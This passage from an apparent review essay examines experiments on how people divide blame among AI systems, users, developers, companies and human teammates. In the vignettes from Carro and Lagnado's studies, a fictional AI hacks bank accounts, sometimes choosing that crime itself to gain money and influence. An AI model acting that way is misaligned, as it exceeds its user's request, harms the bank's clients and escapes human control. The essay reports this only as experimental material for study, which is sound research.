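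Still, arithmetic explains only part of the fall in the company's share in Study 3. The AI gained 4.4 percentage points. If the other parties had all lost the same proportion of their shares to make up that gain, the company would have dropped from 29.5% to 28.1%. It dropped to 23.2%, nearly five points lower. Some of this difference may have gone to the programmer, whose share rose by 2.8 points. Responsibility may therefore shift from a company to one of its own employees as well as to its AI.

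The remainder may also be due to chance. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The p-values were 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company, but ordinary two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for both, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The published figures give a margin of error for the company that runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 13. The 1.4-point fall expected from arithmetic is well within that range.

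Joo advises caution because the results depend on the measure, and notes that people gave the AI less responsibility than the company even when the AI seemed humanlike. Joo's experiments also used different stories and different lists of parties, which could also explain why their results disagree. A better test would give everyone the same scenario and randomly assign some people to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties and others to rate each party separately.

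### What else the descriptions changed

Tay and Tony differ from the plain AI in more than perceived mind. Each has a name, a gender and hobbies, any of which could itself affect blame. Tay was also the name of a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 for posting racist messages, and some participants may have remembered it. But Joo found no difference in how much people liked, trusted or feared Tay compared with the plain AI.

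The wording of Study 2 raises a more serious problem. In the humanlike version, Tay "determined the order" in which workers received the vaccine, while in the plain version, the program "was used to determine" the order. The first wording presents the AI as making the decision, and the second presents it as a tool someone used. Readers might therefore blame Tay more even if the details about his dog and his coffee had no effect. The text in Study 3 says Tony makes decisions intentionally, and Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments show how much apparent intention can increase the blame a robot receives.

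April Young and Andrew Monroe had found the opposite effect with self-driving cars, where describing a car's decisions in mental terms reduced blame. The type of case may explain the conflict. In their sacrificial dilemmas, a car that seemed to think might also seem to have a good reason for its choice, but there is no good reason to show a toddler violent videos. In the path model of blame, an agent's reasons can either excuse an intentional act or make it worse. Nobody has tested this explanation by describing the same AI as having a mind in both kinds of case.

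### Calling a machine a robot

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) changed much less about the AI. In their first study, 145 people read short accounts of workplace and other accidents, such as a metal rod impaling a car worker's shoulder. The accounts attributed the accident to either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" and were otherwise the same. Across 24 settings, the robot label raised ratings of agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29 on seven-point scales.

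Participants also rated how much they blamed a manager who was responsible for employees' safety. The label changed that rating by only 0.03 points, with a margin of error from a 0.08-point fall to a 0.15-point rise. As in Joo's Study 2, people who rated the machine and the human separately blamed the machine more without blaming the human less.

The second study, with 143 people, also measured perceived experience. People saw almost none in either the robots or the machines, and the label made no difference. They still blamed the robots 0.35 points more. In the mediation analysis, perceived agency accounted for about half of that difference. So people can blame a machine more without thinking it can feel. Experience played a larger role in Joo's Study 1 and in Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's mediation analyses, which both measured perceived mind without changing it directly.

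Dawtry and Callan point out that experience could still matter for a machine that seems to feel more than these did, because an AI that could suffer or feel remorse might seem a more fitting target for blame. Joo's descriptions raised agency and experience together, so they can't show whether experience matters on its own.

Two details of the first two studies make the link between perceived mind and blame less clear. One of the three questions in the blame score asked whether the robot or machine caused the accident, so part of the effect could reflect judgments about cause rather than blame. The robot label also includes the word "autonomous", so people may have blamed the robot for acting without outside control, whether or not they pictured it thinking.

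The third study addressed the first problem by dropping the question about cause. Its 282 participants read about a humanoid military robot that opens fire during a raid, and a civilian girl later dies. The robot has better sensors, recognition and navigation in one version, and the two versions also differ in the amount of human oversight. Participants rated the more sophisticated robot higher on agency (4.24 compared with 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 compared with 2.95). They blamed the commanding officer almost equally in the two versions (5.02 and 5.03). They blamed the operator slightly less when the robot was sophisticated (4.73 compared with 4.90), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

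Because the description also varied human oversight, this study can't separate the effects of agency from those of autonomy. Researchers could test scapegoating more cleanly by telling every reader about both the AI's autonomy and its feelings, as Pauketat and colleagues did for Corion, and by collecting separate ratings of the AI, the company and the developers.

### How large are the effects?

The table below compares these experiments by effect size. The figures in the first row are calculated from Joo's published averages. The row on autonomy comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which varied how independently an AI system operated, not how much of a mind it seemed to have.

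| What differed | Measure of blame | Effect on the AI's blame | Effect on blame for humans or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike or plain AI | Separate ratings | +0.37 | Company +0.29 |
| Humanlike or plain AI | Shares of 100% | +0.35 | Company −0.34 |
| More or less sophisticated military robot | Separate ratings | +0.33 | Officer −0.01, operator −0.10 |
| More or less autonomous AI system | Separate ratings | +0.58 | Developer +0.15 |
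| Robot cuts a worker on purpose or by accident | Separate ratings | +1.06 | Company +0.28, developers +0.35 |

Descriptions that make an AI seem to have more of a mind increase the blame it receives by about a third of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to moderate effect. They increase perceived mind considerably more, by 0.75 standard deviations in Joo's Study 3 and by 0.99 for agency in the military study. The deliberate cut affects blame much more than any of these descriptions do, so what a machine seems to intend in a particular case may matter more than how much mind it seems to have in general.

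Blame on a company fell by a sizeable amount only in the row where the shares had to total 100%. Where each party was rated separately, blame on a company or developer did not fall reliably, though there are too few experiments to rule out a small drop.

### Blaming an app along with its developers

In most of these experiments, people only read about an AI. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024), participants first used one. They sorted photographs of mushrooms as edible or inedible with help from an app called Forestly, then imagined that its advice had led them to give a friend a poisonous mushroom.

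In the first study, with 410 people, some users saw visual explanations of the app's classifications, such as highlighted parts of the photograph. They blamed the AI slightly less than users who saw no explanations (3.72 compared with 4.15 out of 7), perhaps because they felt better able to spot a mistake. If users without explanations had been using the app as a scapegoat, those who saw explanations should also have blamed themselves more, but they didn't reliably do so. A second study, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none reliably changed how much people blamed the AI.

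The second study also measured whether people thought the app had a mind of its own. This was unrelated to how much they blamed it (a correlation of 0.01). Mara and colleagues argue for an indirect link, because people who saw more of a mind in the app thought it more responsible for its actions (0.37), and those who thought it more responsible blamed it more (0.30). If perceived mind affected blame only through responsibility, the correlation between perceived mind and blame should be about 0.11, the product of those two figures. The observed correlation is closer to zero, so the indirect link seems weak at best. However, few participants saw much of a mind in the app, which makes any effect harder to detect.

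People who blamed the app more also blamed its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. They did not blame themselves more, and they blamed the friend slightly less, so the correlation isn't just due to some people being harsh judges. People seem to have treated a bad app as the fault of whoever made it. When a program works like a product, blaming the AI may often be another way of blaming the company. A humanlike agent with its own name might weaken that connection, but the ratings of Tay suggest that it doesn't do so easily.

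### What the machine knew

The path model suggests that blame depends on particular mental states, such as knowing that an act will cause harm. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute such states to a robot. The 513 US participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "which can make its own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether dry weather led to many local people falling ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

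Whether Jarvis knew had a large effect on blame (0.22 on a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1), while whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot had a much smaller one (0.04). Participants attributed similar knowledge and desires to all three. They were also about as willing to agree that the robot "knew" as that it "had information", which Stuart and Kneer take as evidence that participants meant "knew" literally. But half the participants had just read that Jarvis knew, so they may only have been repeating the story.

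Later papers tend to report that people judged the three agents alike. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a 2026 study of mock jurors, for example, describes the blame as relatively similar, as does Stuart and Kneer's own abstract. But in Stuart and Kneer's detailed results, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the subcontractor when the pollution made people ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants also blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). This "inverse outcome effect" reverses the usual pattern, in which people tend to blame humans more for worse outcomes.

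Stuart and Kneer suggest that people are reluctant to blame the robot when the harm is real because they want to find a human who can answer for it. If so, a company would find it hardest to shift blame onto its AI when the AI has done real harm. But participants rated only the robot, Jarvis, and not the farming company that put it in charge of the fields, so the experiment can't show whether they blamed the company instead.

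## How does an AI's autonomy change the blame placed on its user and developer?

Stuart and Kneer's participants judged a robot on its own, but people usually contribute to the harm an AI does. A developer builds the system, a user gives it an instruction, and the system then does something harmful, a sequence psychologists call a causal chain. The blame each party receives may depend on how much autonomy the AI has in choosing its goals and means.

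María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested this in five vignette experiments, released in March 2026 as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In most of them, participants from the UK and the US read about a powerful AI that millions of people use. After an exchange with a user, the AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100.

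Carro and Lagnado describe varying the AI's "agency", but explain that they changed only one part of it, autonomy. They didn't measure how much of a mind the AI seemed to have.

### Who chose to hack the bank?

In the second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story. In the first version, Henry orders the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides that hacking is the best way. In the third, he gives no instruction but tells the AI he hopes to fund a political campaign. It infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank.

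| What the AI chooses | Blame (user / AI) | Causing the loss (user / AI) | Foreseeing the loss (user / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 87 / 47 | 82 / 62 | 81 / 52 |
| The means | 50 / 74 | 51 / 80 | 42 / 69 |
| The goal and the means | 49 / 73 | 48 / 78 | 41 / 69 |

Henry's blame fell by 37 points between the first two versions partly because his request changed, not just the AI's autonomy. He goes from a "malicious user" ordering a crime to someone making a fairly harmless request, which people would presumably blame him less for even if he were talking to a human assistant. The blame ratings for the AI are better evidence about autonomy because it hacks the same accounts in both versions, and participants blamed it 26 points more when it had chosen to do so.

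Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means changed the average blame for each party by less than a point. Based on the published figures, the margins of error are about 13 points for the user and 11 for the AI, so a modest effect is possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of choosing the means. This may be because the wrong in this story was the means, breaking into bank accounts, rather than the goal of getting money. The result might be different for an AI that chose a harmful goal.

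Henry still received about half of the possible blame for mentioning his political plans to a chatbot. Participants may have thought he was careless to use such a powerful system, or been reluctant to use the bottom of the scale. In the first experiment, 50 people read only the version where the AI chooses the means. They gave him a similar score of 45, and gave the AI 78.

### When the AI gives the orders

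In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI told Henry either to hack the bank or just to make money quickly, and Henry did the hacking. They compared the answers of these 160 people with those from the second experiment to see how much blame a human and an AI receive for the same act.

| Act | Blame if a human does it | Blame if an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
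| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the AI less than the human for every act, by about 40 points for following orders but only 20 for choosing to hack the bank. Obeying a criminal order excused the AI a good deal but hardly excused the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse an order and don't expect the same of an AI. The scale may exaggerate how much more orders excused the AI, since people already gave the human 87 for obeying and couldn't go much higher when he acted on his own initiative.

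Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, asked 90 UK adults about a case involving only humans, in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. Participants blamed Ben slightly more than Adam, with average ratings of 91 and 83. When an AI carries out the instruction instead, the person who gave it receives more blame than the AI, and the difference is about five times as large.

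The swapped stories are less believable than the originals. In both, the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign. Participants who found this absurd may not have taken the AI's part in the crime seriously, which may have affected their ratings. The swapped stories' readers also came from a separate sample, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, and they were about seven years older on average.

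### Adding the company that built it

The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added a developer who had done something wrong. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer had failed to test it properly, and Henry left it working unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

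| What the AI chooses | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The means | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer more than the AI in both versions. They thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the loss than the one who hadn't tested properly (81 compared with 62), but they didn't blame that developer more. The high blame for both developers fits the path model, in which people can be at fault for an unintended harm if they had a duty to prevent it and could have. But neither version has a careful developer, so the experiment can't show whether people blame developers just for building the system.

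Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the chain affects only how people judge the other humans in it. When the AI chose the means, the user's blame fell from 50 in the second experiment to 36 once the story included a developer (p = 0.044). The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, which could be due to chance. When the user ordered the hack, adding a developer didn't reduce the user's blame.

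This conclusion has two problems. The researchers' analysis found no reliable difference between the user's fall in blame and the AI's, so the developer may have reduced blame for both. The stories also differ in more than the developer's presence, because everyone in the second experiment read about Henry's political campaign, which the story with the developer leaves out. The first experiment also leaves out the campaign, so it is a better baseline. Compared with that experiment, adding the developer lowered the user's blame by about 9 points and the AI's by about 10. A calculation from the published figures shows that the AI's fall is just statistically significant and the user's is not.

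However, the story with the developer also made Henry look worse, because in it he left the AI unsupervised. If that increased the blame he received, the developer's presence may have reduced it by more than these comparisons suggest.

A user who intends harm seems to get no such reduction in blame. When Henry ordered the hack, participants thought the loss was much more likely to have happened without him if the story included the developer (a rating of 59, up from 24). Yet they blamed him as much as they did when the story left the developer out, so they apparently weren't judging him by how much difference he made.

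### Splitting the AI into parts

Many current AI agents combine a language model, which interprets requests and makes a plan, with software tools that carry it out. In the fifth experiment, 160 people read that the language model had planned the hack and that an "agentic tool" had then obtained customers' login details and transferred their money.

When Henry ordered the hack, the blame assigned to him averaged 93, compared with 48 for the language model and 50 for the tool. When the AI chose the means, the averages were 28 for Henry, 70 for the language model and 79 for the tool. The 9-point difference between the tool and the language model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039).

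Henry's blame rating of 28 is well below his 50 in the second experiment and 45 in the first. Splitting the AI therefore lowered his blame by at least as much as adding a developer did, even though it added no person to the story. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only another human can reduce a user's blame. The split did not lower the AI's own blame, as its two parts averaged 75. Perhaps a detailed account of what happened inside the system made Henry's short request seem less important. If so, the way a company or a news report describes an AI's components could affect how much people blame its users.

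### When a therapist is a program

The developer in the bank story is plainly negligent. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, studied a less obvious case. A clinician named Carol recommends a mental health service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later. For some of the 298 participants, the service was BeBetter, a virtual assistant from a company founded by Alex. For the others, it was a helpline founded by Alex, where a man named Ben answered the call. Depending on the version, BeBetter or Ben calmed the patient, followed a script or behaved uncaringly.

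When Ben, the human therapist, was uncaring, people blamed him much more than Alex or Carol. But they blamed BeBetter, the AI therapist, about as much as its developer and the clinician, however it behaved. Overall, the three parties got more blame when the therapist was an AI, but the blame for BeBetter and Ben didn't reliably differ. Much of the extra blame therefore probably fell on Alex and Carol, though Qiao and colleagues don't report a direct test of this.

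People may see a closer connection between a developer and a program than between a trainer and an employee. Ben's trainer can tell him how to treat callers, but Ben decides how to speak to them, whereas BeBetter's developer designed its manner. One participant wrote that the founder should have "trained the software better before playing with people's lives". By this reasoning, a developer can't easily escape blame by pointing out that it was the AI that talked to the patient.

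The finding that people blamed BeBetter and Ben alike is less secure. The study could have missed fairly large differences, because each version of the story had only about 50 participants and the analysis used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The correction raised one p-value from below 0.001 to 0.028. The finding therefore doesn't clearly contradict the bank experiments, in which people blamed an AI less than a human for the same act.

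Some participants excused BeBetter because it lacked a mind. One argued that it "cannot carry ANY culpability" because it isn't a living being with emotions. This argument relies on BeBetter's perceived lack of experience, but the researchers didn't measure how common this view was or whether it predicted blame.

Other evidence suggests that people separate blame from the duty to pay. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

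### Closeness, broken rules, foresight and control

One of psychologists' several explanations for how people assign blame along a chain is that they blame whoever is closest to the harm. This would explain why Cheung and colleagues' participants blamed the attacker more than the man who sent him, and perhaps why people blamed the agentic tool more than the language model. But closeness can't be the main factor, because when Henry ordered the hack, people blamed him almost twice as much as the AI, even though the AI was closest to the harm.

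Another explanation is that people blame whoever broke a rule. In the stories used in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014), a company's computer sends an empty email whenever two employees, Alice and Zoe, are logged in at once. When neither had broken a rule, between 40% and 48% of participants said the one who logged in second was the sole cause of the email. When Zoe logged in first, against company policy, 63% said she alone was the cause, even though the policy had nothing to do with the email.

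Rule-breaking explains why an AI that chooses to hack a bank gets more blame than a user who only asks for money. It also explains why letting the AI choose its own goal doesn't increase its blame, since it breaks the same law either way. But rule-breaking alone doesn't explain why the AI gets 40 points less blame than the user, Henry, when he orders the hack, since both of them do something wrong.

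People may also blame whoever was best placed to foresee the harm. In the second experiment, ratings of foresight rose and fell with blame. But participants rated the AI's foresight at 52 when it followed orders to break into accounts and 69 when it chose to do so itself, although it should have been about as able to foresee the loss in both cases. They may have adjusted their ratings of foresight to match the blame they had already decided on, as the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model predicts. As Reuter and colleagues describe the model, people who want to blame someone exaggerate how far that person intended, caused or foresaw the harm.

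Blame didn't match foresight in other cases either. The two developers differed in foresight but not reliably in blame. Participants thought an uncaring Ben was better able to foresee the patient's self-harm than an uncaring BeBetter, but didn't reliably blame him more.

The remaining explanation is freedom from control. An AI that follows an order seems to have little choice, so the blame goes to the person who gave the order. A human who follows the same order could have refused, so he gets nearly as much blame as if the idea had been his own. Freedom from control explains this difference better than the other explanations do. But an AI that set its own goals did not get more blame than one that chose only the means, as it should have if freedom from control were the whole explanation.

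A combination of control and rule-breaking fits the data best. People seem to put most of the blame on whoever freely chose the wrongful step. They also blame a developer who could have prevented that step and neglected to. The evidence for control is indirect, because Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants how much control each party had.

The bank experiments also can't rule out the effect of perceived mind. In the versions where the AI has more autonomy, it also interprets, analyses and decides, which might make it seem better able to think. Describing the fictional assistant Corion as autonomous made it seem to have more of a mind. An AI that hacks a bank on its own initiative might therefore get more blame because it seems free, because it seems to think, or both. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that limited autonomy, rather than an inability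 to understand morality, shifts responsibility from an AI to its human teammates. The bank experiments are compatible with that idea but don't test it against the alternative.

### Drivers, officers and surgeons

Henry is an ordinary user with no special duty to watch over the AI. People may judge someone in charge of a dangerous machine differently. McManus and Rutchick (2019) studied how much responsibility people assigned to the owner of a self-driving car after a fatal crash, and found that it varied with the features of the car's technology. They concluded that responsibility depends on how much of the decision the owner has handed over to the machine, and on whether the harm comes from something the owner did or only allowed to happen.

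Yet giving a machine more autonomy doesn't always reduce the blame placed on the person responsible for it. The officer in charge of Dawtry and Callan's military robot received almost the same blame in both versions of the story. An officer who deploys a robot has a duty to prevent civilian deaths, and that duty remains when the robot makes more of the decisions.

Surgeons may be in a similar position. In a 2022 survey about surgical robots, *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents held the surgeon most responsible for harm when the surgeon controlled the robot, and the manufacturer most responsible for technical faults. For autonomous robots, no party received a clear majority, but respondents still chose the surgeon most often, despite the surgeon's limited role in the decisions.

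## Who is blamed when a person and an AI share a task?

In the bank-hacking stories, readers knew who had chosen each step, but in joint work this is often unclear. If a loan officer and a program assess applications together and an audit finds that they treated some applicants unfairly, nobody may be able to tell which of them went wrong. Research on who gets the blame seems to conflict. In some experiments, people put more responsibility on a person who works with an AI than on one who works with a colleague, while in others, people seem to use the AI to excuse themselves.

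### A mistake by a loan team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four online experiments that Greg Nyilasy and three colleagues ran with US residents. Participants read about a two-member bank team that checks applicants' payslips and identity documents and decides how much to lend. The first member was always human, either the participant or someone else. The second was either another employee or an unspecified "Artificial Intelligence system". An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but the story didn't indicate which member had made it.

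Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members. A score of 100 puts all of it on the first member, and 0 puts all of it on the teammate.

| Study | People | Mistake | First member | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial records | Employee 1 | 64.6 | 51.4 |
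| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Employee 1 | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients couldn't afford | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discrimination | Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The first member's score was 7 to 13 points higher when the teammate was an AI. One of the paper's tables lists the largest gap as 14 points, but this is probably a misprint, because the averages in the text differ by 13.2 points and only 13.2 fits the rest of the analysis. The seriousness of the mistake made no detectable difference.

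In Study 1, people judging themselves kept slightly less than half of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI, and 41% when it was a human. The AI mainly made people less ready to pass responsibility on, rather than leading them to take the blame for it. In Study 4, people were also easier on themselves than on Jo, by about 8 points with an AI teammate and 10 with a human one.

Because the slider split a fixed total between the person and the AI, it can't show whether people held the person more responsible, the AI less responsible, or both. It also didn't let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's developer. In Studies 2 to 4, the score included a question about who should take most of the punishment, and participants may have chosen the person only because a bank can't discipline a program. Study 1, which asked only about responsibility, found the smallest gap.

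### Is it the AI's autonomy or its mind?

Nyilasy's team attribute the effect to the AI's limited autonomy, since people assume its human teammate can question or overrule it. In Study 2, participants used similar sliders to show which member could have had more freedom, independence and choice in the work. The first employee averaged about 71 with an AI teammate and 53 with a human one. Each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 more points of responsibility. In the mediation analysis, perceived autonomy therefore accounts for about 5.3 points of the 12.2-point effect, with 6.8 unexplained.

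Study 4 instead tested whether people hold a person more responsible when the teammate is an AI because they see less of a mind in it. Participants rated how well the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand how others feel, remember things and make plans. The AI averaged 3.6 out of 7 and the human teammate about 4.8. If this difference explained the extra responsibility, participants who saw less of a mind in the teammate should have assigned more responsibility to the person. There was no reliable link, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. After accounting for perceived mind, participants still assigned the person about 11 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI.

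This favours autonomy, but the study did not test the two explanations equally. Participants judged both autonomy and responsibility by comparing the two members on a slider, but they rated mind for the teammate alone, on a seven-point scale. The autonomy and responsibility ratings may correlate partly because some people push every slider towards the person. The mind score also combines three questions about agency with one about other people's feelings, so an effect of experience could go undetected. A fairer test would measure autonomy and mind in the same way and in the same sample. Better still, researchers could vary them, for example by telling some participants that the AI can approve loans without anyone's consent.

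The team did not preregister any of the four studies, though they chose their sample sizes in advance and published their data and code. The basic effect was only just significant in Study 1, but it is unlikely to be a fluke because it was clear in the three larger or more detailed tests that followed. The lack of preregistration is a bigger concern for the claim about autonomy, which rests on a single study. Study 3 weakened one rival explanation, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and makes them take responsibility to compensate. An AI teammate did not make people feel reliably more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

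### Using an AI as an excuse

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. From three preregistered experiments with 1,259 people in total, they concluded that people attribute responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

In the first experiment, 391 people imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a Tesla to an "Assertive" driving mode and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, where lower scores mean more blame and worse feelings, people rated themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also saw slightly more agency in the car when it was theirs (3.9 compared with 3.5 out of 7). Dong and Bocian used perceived agency as a stand-in for the car's responsibility, which they didn't ask about. Their mediation analysis is hard to interpret because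 the reported total effect (0.39) doesn't equal the sum of the direct and indirect effects (1.21 and 1.31), as it should.

Dong and Bocian's second experiment, run before the release of ChatGPT, gives stronger evidence. Its 587 participants imagined that they or someone called Riley had divided $10 with a stranger after consulting Delphi, an AI that gives moral verdicts. In the selfish version, the person dividing the money kept $8. Participants judged that person on the same scale as before.

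| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Judgment of oneself | Judgment of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves less harshly than Riley when Delphi had approved the split, and more harshly than Riley when it had condemned the split. They therefore seem to treat an AI's approval as an excuse, which they lose if it disapproves. But they judged Riley more harshly after Delphi's approval than after its disapproval. If approval simply moved responsibility to the AI, Riley should have benefited too. Perhaps participants suspected Riley of looking for permission to be selfish.

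In the third experiment, 281 people judged a man or woman who kept $8. People were about 7 points more lenient towards someone of their own gender when Delphi had approved, but this favouritism disappeared when the person decided without Delphi. This comes closest to showing that an AI provides an excuse that wouldn't otherwise exist, although the paper seems to print the significance tests for the two comparisons in the wrong order. Advice from a friend might have provided the same excuse, but none of the experiments included a human adviser.

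These results are compatible with those on loan teams because the studies made different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compared how people judge themselves with how they judge someone else, while Nyilasy's team compared an AI teammate with a human one. The fourth loan experiment made both comparisons, and people favoured themselves over Jo about equally with either teammate. This suggests that people judge themselves more leniently than others whoever they work with, and that an AI is no better an excuse than a human colleague. The situations also differed, since the person with the $10 made the final choice with the AI's explicit approval, while nobody knew what the AI on the loan team had done.

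### Two drivers in one car

Cars with automated driving systems are a clearer case of shared work because a story can specify what the car and the human driver each did. In March 2018, an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian after neither the car nor its backup driver braked in time. Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame for crashes like this. They collected the data for the first two of their five studies in 2017, before the Uber crash.

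In the first study, 786 people read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver rightly stays in lane, but the backup driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. People blamed whoever had made the mistake. The average blame score was 84 out of 100 for a machine that swerved wrongly and 87 for a human who did so, while the partner that had made no mistake scored below 20 in both cases.

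In the other story, the main driver should swerve to avoid a pedestrian but doesn't, and the backup driver fails to step in. The averages below combine ratings of blame and of causing the death. They come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Main driver and backup driver | Main driver's blame | Backup driver's blame |
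|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

People blamed the machine 10 to 15 points less when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine. They blamed the human about the same amount with either kind of partner. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain why the machine received less blame when paired with a human.

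People in the loan experiments may have assigned less responsibility to the AI rather than more to the loan officer. When two human drivers share a car and are rated separately, each gets about 50% of their combined blame. When a machine replaces one of them, the other's share rises to 59% for a main driver and 56% for a backup driver, even though that person's own rating hardly changes. A slider would probably record this as 6 to 9 more points of human responsibility, close to the gaps for loan teams. Testing this explanation would require repeating the loan experiments with a separate rating for each team member.

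The effect may be small among the general public. When Awad and Levine presented the crash as a newspaper article, 375 people blamed the human about 11 points more than the machine. In a repeat with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found the opposite bias. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. They blamed both less in difficult situations, such as when a drunk person jumps in front of the car. But they still blamed the automated car more in unfamiliar situations, which people thought were harder for a machine.

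Each driver in these stories was alone, so no human partner drew attention away from the machine. That explains only part of the conflict, because Awad and Levine's second study also included cars with a single driver, and people blamed human and machine drivers almost equally for failing to swerve (75.7 and 75.6). The bias against machines that drive alone is therefore inconsistent. Franklin and colleagues describe the differences they found as small. Their participants expected a mistake more from the machine than from the human, and this expectation was associated with slightly higher blame.

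### Working independently, or using a tool

In the shared car, one driver has a duty to watch the other. Meier and colleagues removed that duty in three studies, with 628 people in total, by having a human and a machine act independently in driving, medicine and war. In their third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. This resembles the car stories in which only one driver errs. It also suggests that when both err, the machine may be blamed less because the human is supervising it, and not just because a human is present.

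AI driving assistants that only provide information are at the other extreme, because the person keeps control of the car. The philosopher Louis Longin's team found that people regarded such assistants as tools but still attributed some responsibility to them (Dolan, 2023, *Held responsible, yet mere tools*). People did not share responsibility this way with an instrument that had no AI, according to *Who's to Blame? How We Perceive Responsibility in Human-AI Collaborations*, an article on the same research.

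Participants could consistently call the assistant both a tool and responsible if they took "responsible" to mean cause and not fault. But this doesn't explain why they treated the ordinary instrument differently, since its information also affects what the driver does. Perhaps advice from an AI seems more like a judgment than a reading on a dial. Adding an AI to a task can give people another party to hold responsible, even when the AI has no control.

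### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. The idea involves two claims, that people blame an operator who could hardly have prevented the harm, and that this blame spares the company.

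Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested the first claim with 250 people. In each story, a car drives itself for a long time, then reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, had chosen to use the entertainment system or had started daydreaming.

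Participants understood that distraction made it harder for drivers to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness of the situation, and drivers rated as less aware were also rated as less able to avoid the crash. But ratings of that ability did not reliably predict how much responsibility participants gave the driver. They gave the driver roughly 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. None of the distractions shifted responsibility to the car or the manufacturer, and participants judged the daydreaming driver about as harshly as the one who had chosen to read the news.

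Some of this blame may be reasonable. A driver who falls asleep can't avoid a crash either, but people can fault him for falling asleep. Beckers and colleagues' participants may likewise have blamed the distracted drivers for losing concentration, since they assigned those drivers about 10 points more responsibility than the attentive one. But they still assigned the attentive driver most of the responsibility. That is the best evidence here for Elish's first claim, although participants may have taken "responsible" to mean that supervising the car was the driver's job.

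Awad and Levine's second study allows a rough test of the second claim, because it included a fully automated car whose passenger had no part in the driving. The table compares that passenger with a human backup driver when the car fails to avoid the pedestrian.

| Person in the car | Person's blame | Car's or company's blame |
|---|---|---|
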